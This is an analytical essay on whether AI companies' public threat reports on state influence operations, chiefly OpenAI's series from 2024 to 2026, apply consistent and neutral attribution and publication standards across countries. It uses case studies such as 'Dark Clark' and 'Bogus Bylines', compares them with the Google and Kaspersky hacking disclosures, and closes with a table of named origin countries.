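# Consistency and Neutrality in AI Companies' Public Reports on State Influence Operations

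## What these reports are and how they are made

An influence operation is a deceptive, organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments run some of these operations and paid contractors run others, and many rely on the services of a handful of American technology companies. When one of those companies catches an operation, it bans the accounts and sometimes publishes its findings, usually linking the operation to a country. Outsiders can rarely check that link, because most of the evidence stays inside the company. It therefore matters a great deal whether the companies apply the same rules to Russian, Israeli and American operations.

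The definition of an influence operation does not require falsehood. OpenAI's first report on the subject, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), described such operations as attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes without revealing the actors' true identity or intentions. At a forum that OpenAI (2026) held in June, the company's principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, explained why the disguise matters more than the content. He said that most of what the old Russian troll farms posted was ordinary opinion, such as a preference for one candidate over another, and that the harm came from a Russian employee posting it as an American. A voter who asks ChatGPT for a tweet in favour of a candidate does nothing wrong, but someone associated with Chinese law enforcement who makes nearly the same request and posts the result from a fake account is interfering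 in an election.

A threat report is a company's published account of misuse that it found on its service and acted against. Disruption is the action it took, which means banning the accounts and, often, passing information to other companies or to authorities. Attribution is the judgement about who is responsible. A company may name only a country, or it may identify the operator, who runs the accounts, or the sponsor, who orders or pays for the work. A company that reports "accounts originating in Russia" has not said that the Russian government is responsible for them.

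### Who publishes

The oldest report on Meta's own list (Meta, 2024) is an update on information operations that the company, then called Facebook, published in September 2017. For about two and a half years, it mostly announced takedowns one at a time, often naming the countries of origin in the headline. It started publishing monthly round-ups in early 2020 and replaced them with quarterly "adversarial threat reports" in 2022. Meta calls most of the activity in these reports "coordinated inauthentic behavior," meaning networks that use fake accounts to mislead people about who they are.

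It is unclear whether Meta still publishes regularly. Its list of reports ends in December 2024 with the report on that year's third quarter, and Meta last updated the page that month. Meta later published a report on the first quarter of 2025, but that doesn't show that it still publishes every quarter.

Google's threat analysts have issued a bulletin since 2020. It consists mostly of short entries giving the number of YouTube channels and other accounts the company closed. In January 2025, Google also described how state-linked groups had used its Gemini models. Microsoft writes about groups that it tracks under code names. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) takes its title from one of them, Storm-2035. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began exposing influence operations in 2025. It is harder to establish how regularly any of the three publishes now than when they started.

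OpenAI is still publishing its series, which started in February 2024 with a report on state-affiliated hackers and turned to influence operations that May. By October, when it published *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January. For a while the reports covered a mix of cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, included both romance scams and four covert influence operations. The later reports are narrower. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covered two clusters of accounts from China, the August report covered one Russian campaign, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covered one Russian and one Iranian operation. A narrow report has more room for evidence, but it also makes the choice of case more noticeable.

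OpenAI says it has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Comparing that count with the 20-odd disruptions of 2024 does not show how many cases the company has not made public, because the 2024 figure includes more than influence operations.

### From a suspicious account to a published report

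OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests. Nimmo's team, called Intelligence and Investigations, handles the less clear cases, where a harmless user and a propagandist might type the same thing. OpenAI's investigators said at the June forum that refusing to write any political tweet would be overkill. Instead, they use software, much of it AI, to find the small minority of suspect accounts among many innocent ones.

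The investigators then have to work out which accounts belong together. Some operations appear to be a dozen people working together, each with a ChatGPT account. Others run many personas from a single account. In a case OpenAI reported in October 2024, somebody used the company's programming interface to give the model a personality, have it reply to a tweet, and then do the same with a different personality, for what looked like hundreds of social media accounts. An operation of this size is conspicuous and depends on one supplier. OpenAI's ban took it offline for about ten weeks.

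Investigators next look for the same text in public, because a draft influences nobody until it is posted. For Storm-2035, an Iranian operation that wrote about the American and British elections, OpenAI matched comments to more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram, and articles to five websites. Matching also gives a first impression of the audience. Some posts in the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, a Chinese operation against new American data centers, had about three views, which one investigator suspected came from himself, Nimmo and the operator.

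Attribution begins with judging an operation's origin, and the same Chinese case shows that confidence falls as investigators move from the country to the operator to the sponsor. The users wrote in Chinese and kept Beijing office hours, which is evidence of the country. OpenAI's investigators also found indications that the operator was probably a private technology company. Drafts of work reports suggested to them that this company was probably working for provincial government bodies, which would make those bodies the sponsor.

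Then the company bans the accounts and shares what it knows. This can improve the attribution later. After OpenAI passed on its Storm-2035 findings, Meta confirmed that the Instagram account had an Iranian connection. The company may also share information with governments. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI gave details of both operations to the relevant authorities in October 2026.

Publication is the last step, and OpenAI's investigators treat it as part of the disruption because a covert operation is harder to run once its methods are public. But a company doesn't have to publish anything when it bans an operation. The publication threshold is the rule, stated or unstated, by which a company chooses which disrupted operations to make public.

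OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the August report, is a good example of the finished product. It has separate parts for the actor, the AI activity, the non-AI activity and the impact. Russian users had ChatGPT write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. OpenAI's models had not generated the articles on the institute's website, and investigators who checked a sample of 36 found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI also wrote that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute, and that it could not determine how they related to the operators in Russia. Separating the AI activity from the non-AI activity is useful because readers would otherwise attribute the whole operation to AI.

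### What an AI company sees and what a platform sees

An AI company holds the prompts, uploaded files and drafts, and often the operation's office paperwork, which a social media platform would not normally have. The Chinese operators in the June 2026 report had ChatGPT edit their internal work reports. In the February 2026 collection, one user's status updates revealed a Chinese operation that was running without OpenAI's models.

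The AI company knows much less about what happens to the text after it leaves the chat window. It has to search for the posts like any outside researcher, and it misses whatever the operators wrote by hand or with a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives an example involving a competitor's model. It links an operation that Anthropic had exposed that year to the actor behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted in 2024, a connection that neither company could have made from its own logs.

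A platform sees the other half of an operation, the distribution: which accounts act together, where they connect from, who follows them and how far a post travels. It can also act against that distribution. When OpenAI caught the Israeli firm Stoic generating comments and fake biographies in 2024, Meta banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter, KQED reported. Nimmo said at the time that AI helps operators with volume and translation but doesn't solve their main problem, which is getting the material in front of people credibly. The platform usually can't see the instruction behind a post. It also sees only the activity on its own service, so nobody sees the whole of an operation spread over X, Telegram and a dozen websites.

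### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI uses the six-category Breakout Scale to describe how far an operation has got. Nimmo, who leads on these cases at OpenAI, devised the scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

1. The operation stays on one platform and real people hardly pick it up. OpenAI (2025) put a later round of Storm-2035 here: its tweets typically drew 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.
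2. The operation either posts on several platforms without breaking out on any, or breaks out of its first community but stays on one platform. OpenAI gave this rating to IUVM, an Iranian outlet whose accounts on three networks had 10, 76 and 274 followers.
3. The material appears on several platforms and reaches real communities there, without mainstream media coverage. The Burke Institute campaign came in at the lower end, mainly on the strength of Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.
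4. The material leaves social media and established news outlets carry it.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people take it up.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it carries a call for violence.

The scale measures how far an operation spreads, so a high rating does not prove that it changed anyone's mind. The steps are also uneven, since a single remark by a politician can give an operation a higher rating than a hundred thousand video views.

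Two older cases show how much a rating depends on what investigators can find. In October 2024, OpenAI placed "Stop News", a Russian operation aimed partly at Africa, in Category 3, largely because of apparent "information partnerships". When OpenAI (2025) looked again, the operation's main X account had 172 followers. One video had drawn 63,300 views, but there was no sign that the media had cited any of the videos. For another operation, "Vague Focus", OpenAI rated only the public-facing part, at the low end of Category 2, and said it had too little evidence to assess the covert part. The scale has no category for private approaches to people, which may be the more dangerous activity.

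### "Dark Clark"

The Russian operation in the October 2026 report targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and other Latin American countries. Much of it aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and some aimed to influence domestic politics. The operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia.

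The operators used ChatGPT mainly for bureaucracy. In most cases, OpenAI saw them writing reports to an unknown superior rather than creating campaign material. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes exceptions: fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online, and false claims that spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

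The most elaborate part of the operation took place almost entirely outside the chatbot. The Social Research Center presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. Its apparent head, "Mia Clark", was a fake persona, and the operation was named after her. According to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026), the operators used the persona to hire researchers and pay their salaries. OpenAI found more than 60 articles published by the center, many of them original work. As far as OpenAI could tell, the staff did not know they were working for Russians.

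OpenAI gave the highest rating, Category 5, to a different scheme, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. The operators said that in May 2026 they sent schools an email that purported to come from Lima's regional education directorate. It told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, that a Polish report followed, and that a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. The operation did not qualify for Category 6 because a suggestion from one legislator is not yet a policy response.

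The later links in this chain, the articles and the politician's reaction, are public. The first link, that the fake email caused the event, comes from the operators' own reports. OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", because it had caught them taking credit for events they had nothing to do with. The rating is reasonable on the scale's terms, since a politician did respond to the story, but it does not measure the whole campaign, most of which never reached a parliament.

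OpenAI did not name the organisation behind the operation. It saw possible connections to Politology, also called La Compania, reportedly a successor to the influence network of the late Wagner chief Yevgeny Prigozhin. The operators had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and had claimed credit for stunts previously linked to it, including an invented story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. But operators who exaggerate to their bosses might well claim someone else's stunts, and OpenAI could not determine whether the two groups were the same. Lautman adds that a February investigation based on leaked documents found that Russia's foreign intelligence service controlled Politology. If both links held, the operation would lead to the Russian state, but OpenAI established neither.

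### "Bogus Bylines"

The Iranian operation used ChatGPT more for writing the propaganda itself. Its users wrote their prompts mainly in Persian and also used VPNs. They had the model polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and draft emails offering the articles to editors. They signed the articles with the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in roughly a dozen small and medium outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. The articles appeared more often after the war began. The users also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

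One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the platforms' own data contradicted this. X showed a connection through a "West Asia" version of its Android app, and Instagram placed his account in Iran. OpenAI had the drafts attributed to him, but the evidence of his location came from the platforms.

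OpenAI gave the operation two ratings, Category 4 for the articles and Category 2 for the comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. Two ratings are more informative than an average, but Category 4 still covers a wide range of success. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that is its potential audience and doesn't show how many people read the planted articles. NPR identified two of the publishers. One, the British site Middle East Monitor, carried at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. The other was the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without review, so an article there is weaker evidence of breakout than one that an editor accepted.

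The attribution is less specific than for "Dark Clark". OpenAI said the activity looked like the work of a commercial actor running a campaign for hire, but it said it could not identify the actor, and it named no client. Yet the agency story that The Straits Times carried presented the report as the latest example of how easily "state actors" can exploit AI tools. OpenAI had given a country of origin and a guess at a business model for the Iranian case, and the press added the word "state".

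## What consistency and neutrality require

Consistency means applying the same thresholds, evidence rules and labels to like cases. Neutrality means that a company's treatment of a case does not depend on which state is behind the operation, whom it targets or the company's own interests. A company can have one without the other. A company that followed a rule of exposing only operations from countries under American sanctions would be consistent but not neutral, and one that picked its cases at random would be neutral but inconsistent.

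### Four kinds of equal treatment

People who want a company to treat every state the same may be asking for any of four things. The most basic is that the company apply the same rule to the same conduct. If OpenAI bans a Russian user for faking an email from a Peruvian education office, it should also ban an American who does the same.

They may also want the same standard of proof, so that a company needs as much evidence to name a friendly government as a hostile one. Outsiders struggle to check this, as two hacking cases in OpenAI's October 2025 collection show. In one, OpenAI found Korean-language users whose work overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomats that the security firm Trellix had described. The language, time zones and topics were all consistent with North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not make an attribution. In the other, it wrote that a group of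 Chinese-language users showed the hallmarks of work for Chinese intelligence. OpenAI may well have applied the same standard to both, since at least one person in the Chinese case had reportedly registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that also sent phishing messages, which is stronger evidence than a time zone. But OpenAI did not say how much evidence each conclusion required.

Consistency also requires applying the same publication threshold to every network. A company could ban every network it catches, demand the same proof in each case, and publish only accurate reports, yet still report only the networks from hostile states. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had "disrupted and reported" over 40 networks since February 2024, a figure that excludes any networks it disrupted but did not report.

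The last possible demand is that a company publish the same number of cases about each state, which none of the other demands implies. Suppose state A runs 40 operations on a company's service and state B runs 4. The company finds half of each state's operations, and half of those it finds are serious enough to publish. It will publish ten cases about A and one about B, even though it treated the two states identically. To publish two cases about each, it would have to publish everything it found about B but only a tenth of what it found about A, which would mean applying a different threshold to each state.

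A lopsided count doesn't prove fairness either. If A and B each ran 20 operations and the company found ten from each, it could still publish all ten of A's and only one of B's. The published count would again be ten to one, this time because of bias. In its June 2025 report, OpenAI said that several of the ten cases probably came from China and that it had also disrupted abuse from many other countries. Neither fact shows whether it applied the same rules to each country. To judge that, readers would need to know what it found and left out.

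### Conduct-based and regime-based rules

In December 2020, Facebook stated a rule based on conduct. Gleicher and Agranovich wrote in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia*, which explained three takedowns, that the company looks at "behavior rather than content, no matter who's behind them". Facebook removed the networks because the people running them had used fake accounts to mislead others about who they were. The sponsor still mattered a little, because Facebook had a specific policy against such behavior on behalf of a foreign or government entity. But that policy applied to every government, and one of the three networks had links to people in the French military.

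Investigators applying a conduct-based rule still have to find out who wrote a comment, because the same words can come from a voter or from a foreign official hiding their identity. They treat identity as evidence of deception, whereas under a regime-based rule it is part of what makes the act an offence, or at least part of what makes it worth pursuing.

OpenAI has moved back and forth between reasons that could apply to any government and reasons specific to authoritarian regimes. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), it explained its concern about state-linked groups by citing their technology, money and skilled staff, which any capable government has. In October 2024, it wrote of attempts to abuse its models "for harmful ends". It brought in authoritarian regimes in February 2025, when it said that building "democratic AI" included preventing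 them from using AI to amass power, control their citizens, or threaten or coerce other states. OpenAI repeated the sentence in June, and by October 2025 it was describing democratic AI as shaped by "the democratic principles America has always stood for".

The summary that opened the February 2026 report no longer included the sentence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, included a stronger version. In August, OpenAI again dropped the reference to regimes and defined influence operations only by their deceptiveness. The October 2026 report opens without a mission statement.

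In 2025, OpenAI tied authoritarian regimes to repression and coercion, and listed covert influence operations separately, as something to stop whoever ran them. In June 2026, it wrote of stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" from covertly interfering "in democratic societies", which limits both who runs an operation and whom it targets. On a literal reading, a democracy that ran fake accounts in an authoritarian country would fall outside the mission on both counts. The African side of "Stop News" would also fall outside it wherever the audience lived under a dictator.

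It would be unfair to treat a mission statement as a full account of how a company enforces its rules. OpenAI has acted against operations from a wider range of countries than its language suggests. Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024) reported that the company's first set of takedowns included operations tied to Israel as well as to Russia and China. The wording is evidence of what OpenAI thinks the work is for, and perhaps of where it looks first, but it is weak evidence that the company would decline to act against a democracy it had caught running an influence operation.

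A regime-based rule also has two practical drawbacks. First, somebody has to decide which governments are authoritarian, and OpenAI did not define the word in June 2026. Second, the company can't apply the rule until it knows the sponsor. OpenAI could not name a sponsor for "Dark Clark" or "Bogus Bylines", but it could ban both because it established that they had lied about who they were.

A company can describe what is alarming about a user's conduct without referring to the regime behind it, though someone who prefers regime-based language might answer that such language captures something real. OpenAI's October 2025 report had a chapter on Chinese users whom the company suspected of government links. One had asked ChatGPT for a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records, so that the authorities would have early warning when "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs,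 a mostly Muslim minority, were travelling. Most readers will find this more alarming because of what the Chinese state does to Uyghurs. But a company could describe the alarming part as tracking people's movements because of their ethnicity, and it would then have a rule it could apply to any police force.

### The argument for neutrality between states

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

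1. Deceiving people about who is speaking to them wrongs them, whoever does it.
2. Readers cannot trust a publisher that exposes only some of the deceivers.
3. A global service has users everywhere, so its duties do not stop at the home country's border.
4. Therefore a company should ban, attribute and publish without regard to the flag.

The claim about deception is the easiest to accept, but one objection is that these operations often achieve nothing. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats whether such campaigns influence public opinion as an open question, and OpenAI found no meaningful breakout in its June 2026 cases. If nobody changes their mind, it is hard to say who has been harmed. One answer is that a lie can wrong people without persuading them. The audience had a right to know that the "neighbour" was a foreign soldier, and the soldier deliberately hid it.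 Doubts about impact also don't justify exposing only adversaries' operations, because they apply to those operations too.

A harder case is when deception serves a good cause, as when an agent poses as a disillusioned fighter to talk recruits out of joining ISIS. But every government believes its own causes are good, and a company has little ability to judge between them. A network of fake accounts also reaches many people who were never going to join such a group. These are strong reasons for a company not to grant exemptions on a government's word, even if such deception is sometimes justified.

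The premise about trust can be made precise with some invented numbers. Say a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an allied state ran an influence operation on a service this year. The company would detect such an operation half the time. If it publishes everything it detects, a year without a report should bring the reader's estimate down to one in three, because

P(operation | silence) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

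If the company never publishes cases about allies, it would have been silent either way, so the estimate stays at 50%. A reader who doesn't know about the policy may wrongly take the silence as reassurance.

Selective publication does not make a report about Russia false, just as a burglar's conviction is sound even if the police let another burglar go. But readers also use the whole series of reports to judge which countries run influence operations, and missing cases can mislead them. Omissions also matter for an individual report when most of the evidence is inside the company, because readers are then relying on the company's fairness, and a pattern of omissions is a reason to doubt it.

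Selective reporting does less damage when a company is open about it. In its chapter on Chinese government-linked users, OpenAI said it was drawing on a selection of its disruptions and called the result "a limited snapshot", which warns readers against generalising. It would help more if the company said how it made the selection.

The premise that AI companies have users everywhere is not literally true. OpenAI blocks its service in some countries, including Russia and North Korea, and a company may reasonably feel more responsible for its own society than for others. But influence operations can also deceive people who are not customers. The teachers in Lima who received the fake email may never have used ChatGPT. A special duty to the home public could justify extra effort on elections there, but it is much harder to use that duty to justify silence when the home government or its allies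 deceive people elsewhere.

### The argument for priority

The opposing argument also starts from plausible premises:

1. The companies answer to democratic law, and democratic governments answer to courts and voters.
2. Threats differ in scale and harm.
3. Exposing one's own side may endanger lawful operations.
4. Therefore a company may put adversaries first and stay quiet about allies.

Differences in scale are a reason to put some cases first, but only the appeals to law and to danger could justify staying quiet.

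In a democracy, voters can remove a government that abuses covert propaganda, courts can restrain it and reporters can investigate it. People in authoritarian states have few of these remedies, so exposure from outside may do more good there. But the remedies belong to citizens of the country that runs the operation. A Malian who reads fake posts from a foreign army cannot vote in that army's country, and the voters there cannot punish an operation they have never heard of. Someone who would give priority to exposing authoritarian operations might reply that democracies' secrets tend to come out eventually and that nobody elected an AI company to speed up the process. That is a fair reason for a company to obey a lawful order to keep quiet, but not for it to keep quiet without one.

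The premise about scale has the best evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts across scores of platforms, based on status reports that one Chinese user had fed into ChatGPT. According to the user, the tactics included forging documents and impersonating American officials to frighten critics. An investigations team with limited hours would be foolish to give a marketing firm with a dozen accounts the same attention as this effort just to keep a balance between countries.

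But this supports ranking by harm, which is a neutral rule. A company that ranks by harm will often put China first, and it will also put an ally first when the ally runs the biggest operation. Regime type has some use as a shortcut for judging harm, since an operator's government may also be able to jail the people it harasses online. A threatening message is more serious when it comes from a state that can arrest the recipient's parents, and OpenAI described the Chinese effort as suppressing dissent offline as well as online. Still, when a company has the facts of a case, it should rely on them instead of regime type.

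Estimates of scale can also be wrong. OpenAI rated "Stop News" Category 3 because of its apparent partnerships, but VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference, and independent researchers later found that these were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to British websites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2, and it deserves credit for correcting an error that had exaggerated a Russian operation's reach. But a company that looks hardest at the states it already considers most dangerous will collect the most evidence about them, and that evidence will then seem to confirm its ranking.

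The remaining problem is the danger to lawful operations. Influence reporting is too new to have produced many public cases, but companies that investigate hacking have faced this problem for years.

### Google in 2021 and "Slingshot" in 2018

Many security firms stay silent about hacking by friendly governments. In MIT Technology Review's *Google's top security teams unilaterally shut down a counterterrorism operation* (2021), Sasha Romanosky, a former Pentagon official who has studied private investigations of hacking, said that the firms "typically don't attribute US-based operations" and "politely move aside". Some remove "friendly" malware from their customers' machines without making the discovery public.

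Google shut down a hacking campaign that MIT Technology Review later reported was a live counterterrorism operation by a Western government allied with the United States. Blechová, in *Google shutting down an active counterterrorism operation (2020)*, dates the discovery of the first attacks to February 2020 and a second wave to October. The hackers used a watering hole, a website that infects visitors' devices, and exploited 11 previously unknown flaws in software for iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers. Project Zero, the Google team that hunts for such flaws, began publishing its findings in January 2021, and Google had the flaws fixed. MIT Technology Review published its report two months later. Gizmodo noted that the magazine did not reveal how it knew, and the government and the targets remain unnamed.

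Some Google employees argued that counterterrorism operations should not be disclosed. Others said the company's job was to protect its users. According to an extract from the magazine's article that corbet (2021) posted on LWN, a Linux news site, Google's justification was that someone else will eventually use a flaw that a Western government exploits today, so the right choice is always to fix it. A reader from Austria wrote in the LWN comments that people there have "exactly zero legal protection" against American intelligence agencies.

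Of the four kinds of equal treatment, Google did well on conduct and badly on publication. It applied a conduct-based rule, closing the security holes regardless of who was using them, but it did not name the government responsible. Pixel Envy's *When Google Burned a U.S.-Allied Counterterrorism Operation* quotes the magazine's reporter, Patrick Howell O'Neill, who pointed out that Project Zero never formally attributes hacking, but that Google's Threat Analysis Group does and had also worked on the case. The teams knew who the hackers and the targets were. Readers used to Google naming China, Russia and North Korea could not tell that this "expert" group worked for a friendly government. In 2019 Google also released research without attribution on what may have been an American hacking group, although that operation was already over.

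Security researchers disagreed about whether Google should have closed the holes at all. The Pwnie Awards, the field's mock prizes, gave one to the shutdown (*The 2022 Pwnie Winner For Lamest Vendor Response*, 2022). Michael Coppola later argued in an essay that Google had single-handedly destroyed an ally's capability. The blog Pixel Envy replied that the danger of exposing a flaw varies from case to case, while the danger of leaving it open is "fixed and known" because the wrong people will find it sooner or later.

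Kaspersky's case had the nationalities reversed. On 9 March 2018, the Moscow-based security company announced that it had found "Slingshot", spyware that had been active for at least six years and reached its victims through hacked routers in Africa and the Middle East. SecurityWeek reported roughly 100 targets, including people and organisations, mainly in Kenya and Yemen. Kaspersky named no state. Current and former American intelligence officials then told CyberScoop that the spyware belonged to the US military's Joint Special Operations Command, which used it to watch members of ISIS and al-Qaeda in internet cafés (*Kaspersky's 'Slingshot' report burned an ISIS-focused intelligence operation*).

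The officials feared that the United States would lose a valuable source of intelligence and that soldiers might die. These fears are serious, but the officials were anonymous and had an interest in the program, and CyberScoop reported no deaths. One former official thought the military had probably already abandoned some of its infrastructure, then added that "it happens sometimes and we're accustomed to dealing with it". Several American researchers told CyberScoop that Kaspersky was simply protecting its clients.

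Sources disagree about whether Kaspersky knew what it had found. A senior intelligence official was sure that it did, while a source close to the company said that technical evidence could not have settled the question. Kaspersky was in court at the time over a US government-wide ban on its products, so critics could easily point to a motive. An American company that exposes Russian operations while seeking the American government's favor should expect the same suspicion in Moscow, and some of it will be reasonable.

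Both companies withheld names, but this did little to reduce the danger, because publishing the technique was enough to end the operation. The argument from danger is weaker for influence operations. A company can end one quietly by banning the accounts, so there is usually no live operation left to protect by the time it publishes. Telling people that a foreign army runs their local news page also doesn't tip off a terrorist whose computer someone is watching. Some people may still be at risk, including local staff who, like the researchers in "Dark Clark", did not know whom they were working for. That is a good reason to leave out their names, but seldom a reason to leave out the state's.

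Neutrality also matters more for AI companies than for security firms because of who can see the evidence. Malware sits on victims' machines, where rival firms can find it. The American companies Romanosky describes could choose not to report on Slingshot, and the public still learned of it from a Russian company. One could even defend an arrangement in which each country's companies expose the other side's operations. But only the company that runs a chatbot holds the prompts and drafts, so no competitor can supply them if that company doesn't disclose them.

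### Two identical networks

Suppose an American AI company finds two networks on the same morning. Each has 5,000 followers and 100 fake personas posing as residents of the same West African country. The posts are identical except that the names of two foreign armies are swapped. In each case, a user has uploaded a work report on a military unit's letterhead. One unit belongs to a US adversary and the other to a US ally. Facebook reported a fairly similar case in December 2020, when it announced in a single post that it had removed opposing French and Russian networks.

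The company should ban both, but attribution is harder. An investigator may argue that the adversary has done this many times before, so its letterhead is probably genuine, while the ally's could be a forgery meant to embarrass it. This reasoning can be unbiased, because past behavior is evidence, and the same standard of proof can lead to different conclusions when the background odds differ. But investigators estimate those odds partly from earlier threat reports. If companies have underreported allies' operations, the allies' clean record is partly a result of that underreporting, and an investigator who relies on it carries the old bias into the new case.

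The argument from scale does not apply to publication, because the networks are the same size. Democratic accountability now favours disclosure, since the ally's parliament can question its generals only if it learns what they did. If the company publishes only the adversary's network, people in the West African country will learn that one army lied to them and may conclude that the other did not. They would be worse informed about the ally than if the company had said it found two networks and would name neither sponsor.

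Suppose the ally's defence ministry calls to say that three of the people who wrote the posts are still in the country and that a militia will kill them if the company publishes. The company should wait and check what it can, and it should do the same if the adversary's ministry makes the same claim. In practice the adversary probably won't call, and the company probably wouldn't believe it if it did, so an exception that is neutral as written will mostly help allies. The company can limit this unfairness by waiting only until the three writers are safe, then publishing the ally's network too.

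## Which states are named, and what the counts can show

Russia, China and Iran account for about four in five of the influence cases counted here from OpenAI's reports between May 2024 and October 2026. None of the cases traces back to the US government or a government in Western Europe. The counts leave out any networks that OpenAI found but didn't publish, which outsiders can't see.

The table lists each case under the date of the report that described it, and leaves out scams, hacking, surveillance tools and fake job applicants. It includes "VAGue Focus" because its operators ran fake journalist accounts on X as well as trying to buy information. It counts an operation again if it came back after a ban, because OpenAI wrote about it again. Each case needs a clear country of origin, or at least a clear country that it dealt with, which excludes a few comment networks from October 2024.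 Leaving those out is probably why the table has slightly fewer cases than the 30 operations OpenAI says it has exposed. "Origin" means where the activity seemed to come from, whether or not the government there ordered it.

| Report | Operation | Origin | Main audience or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bad Grammar | Russia | Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states, US |
| May 2024 | Doppelganger | Russia | Europe and North America |
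| May 2024 | Spamouflage | China | China's critics, in several languages |
| May 2024 | IUVM | Iran | Foreign readers of pro-Iranian articles |
| May 2024 | Stoic ("Zero Zeno") | Israel | War in Gaza, Indian election |
| Aug 2024 | Storm-2035 | Iran | War in Gaza, Israel at the Olympics, US election |
| Oct 2024 | Stop News | Russia | Africa and Britain |
| Oct 2024 | A2Z | Not clear | Azerbaijan and its neighbours |
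| Oct 2024 | Rwandan comment network | Rwanda | Rwandan election |
| Feb 2025 | Sponsored Discontent | China | Latin America, Chinese dissidents |
| Feb 2025 | Accounts linking IUVM and Storm-2035 | Iran | Foreign readers |
| Feb 2025 | Ghana election network | Not clear | Ghanaian election |
| June 2025 | Sneer Review | China | Taiwan, Pakistan, US |
| June 2025 | High Five | Philippines | Philippine politics |
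| June 2025 | VAGue Focus | China | US and Europe |
| June 2025 | Helgoland Bite | Russia | German election |
| June 2025 | Uncle Spam | China | US politics |
| June 2025 | Storm-2035 (returning) | Iran | US, Britain, Ireland, Venezuela |
| Oct 2025 | Stop News (returning) | Russia | Africa and Britain |
| Oct 2025 | Nine—emdash Line | China | Philippines, Vietnam, Hong Kong, US |
| Feb 2026 | Trolling Stone | Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and others | Argentina |
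| Feb 2026 | No Bell | Russia | Sub-Saharan Africa |
| Feb 2026 | Fish Food | Russia | Several languages, plans for Africa |
| Feb 2026 | "Cyber special operations" | China | Dissidents, Japan's prime minister |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon | China | US, Chinese people overseas |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | China | US, Taiwan, Japan, Italy |
| Aug 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Germany, France, US and others |
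| Oct 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | Latin America |
| Oct 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Iran | English-language readers |

### Three states and six exceptions

Russia and China have nine entries each and Iran has five, which makes 23 of the 29, or 79%. Two entries are returns of earlier operations, and a third, from February 2025, concerned a link between two Iranian operations that OpenAI had already exposed. Removing those three leaves 20 of 26, or 77%, so the three countries' combined share changes little, but Iran's total drops from five to three.

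Of the other six entries, Israel, Rwanda and the Philippines account for one each, two are of unclear origin, and one is spread across at least three countries. Five of the six date from June 2025 or earlier, and only one is among the eleven entries since then. This may be chance, since a random ordering of the 29 entries would put at most one of the six in the last eleven about 24% of the time.

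The first collection was the most varied for its size. OpenAI had stopped five operations from four countries in three months. Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) reported that Spamouflage used the models to debug code and write posts in four languages, while Doppelganger used them to turn news articles into Facebook posts. The firm Stoic ran the Israeli operation.

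OpenAI also linked the Philippine operation, "High Five", to a company, the marketing firm Comm&Sense. The firm's accounts used ChatGPT to analyse posts about President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., suggest themes for replies, and write comments of up to ten words in bulk, typically praising Marcos or criticising Vice-President Sara Duterte. A sales pitch mentioned five TikTok channels for promoting the president's agenda, and OpenAI found all five. The Philippines is a treaty ally of the United States, so "High Five" and Stoic are evidence against the idea that OpenAI reports only operations from hostile countries. In both cases, though, it named a firm rather than a state.

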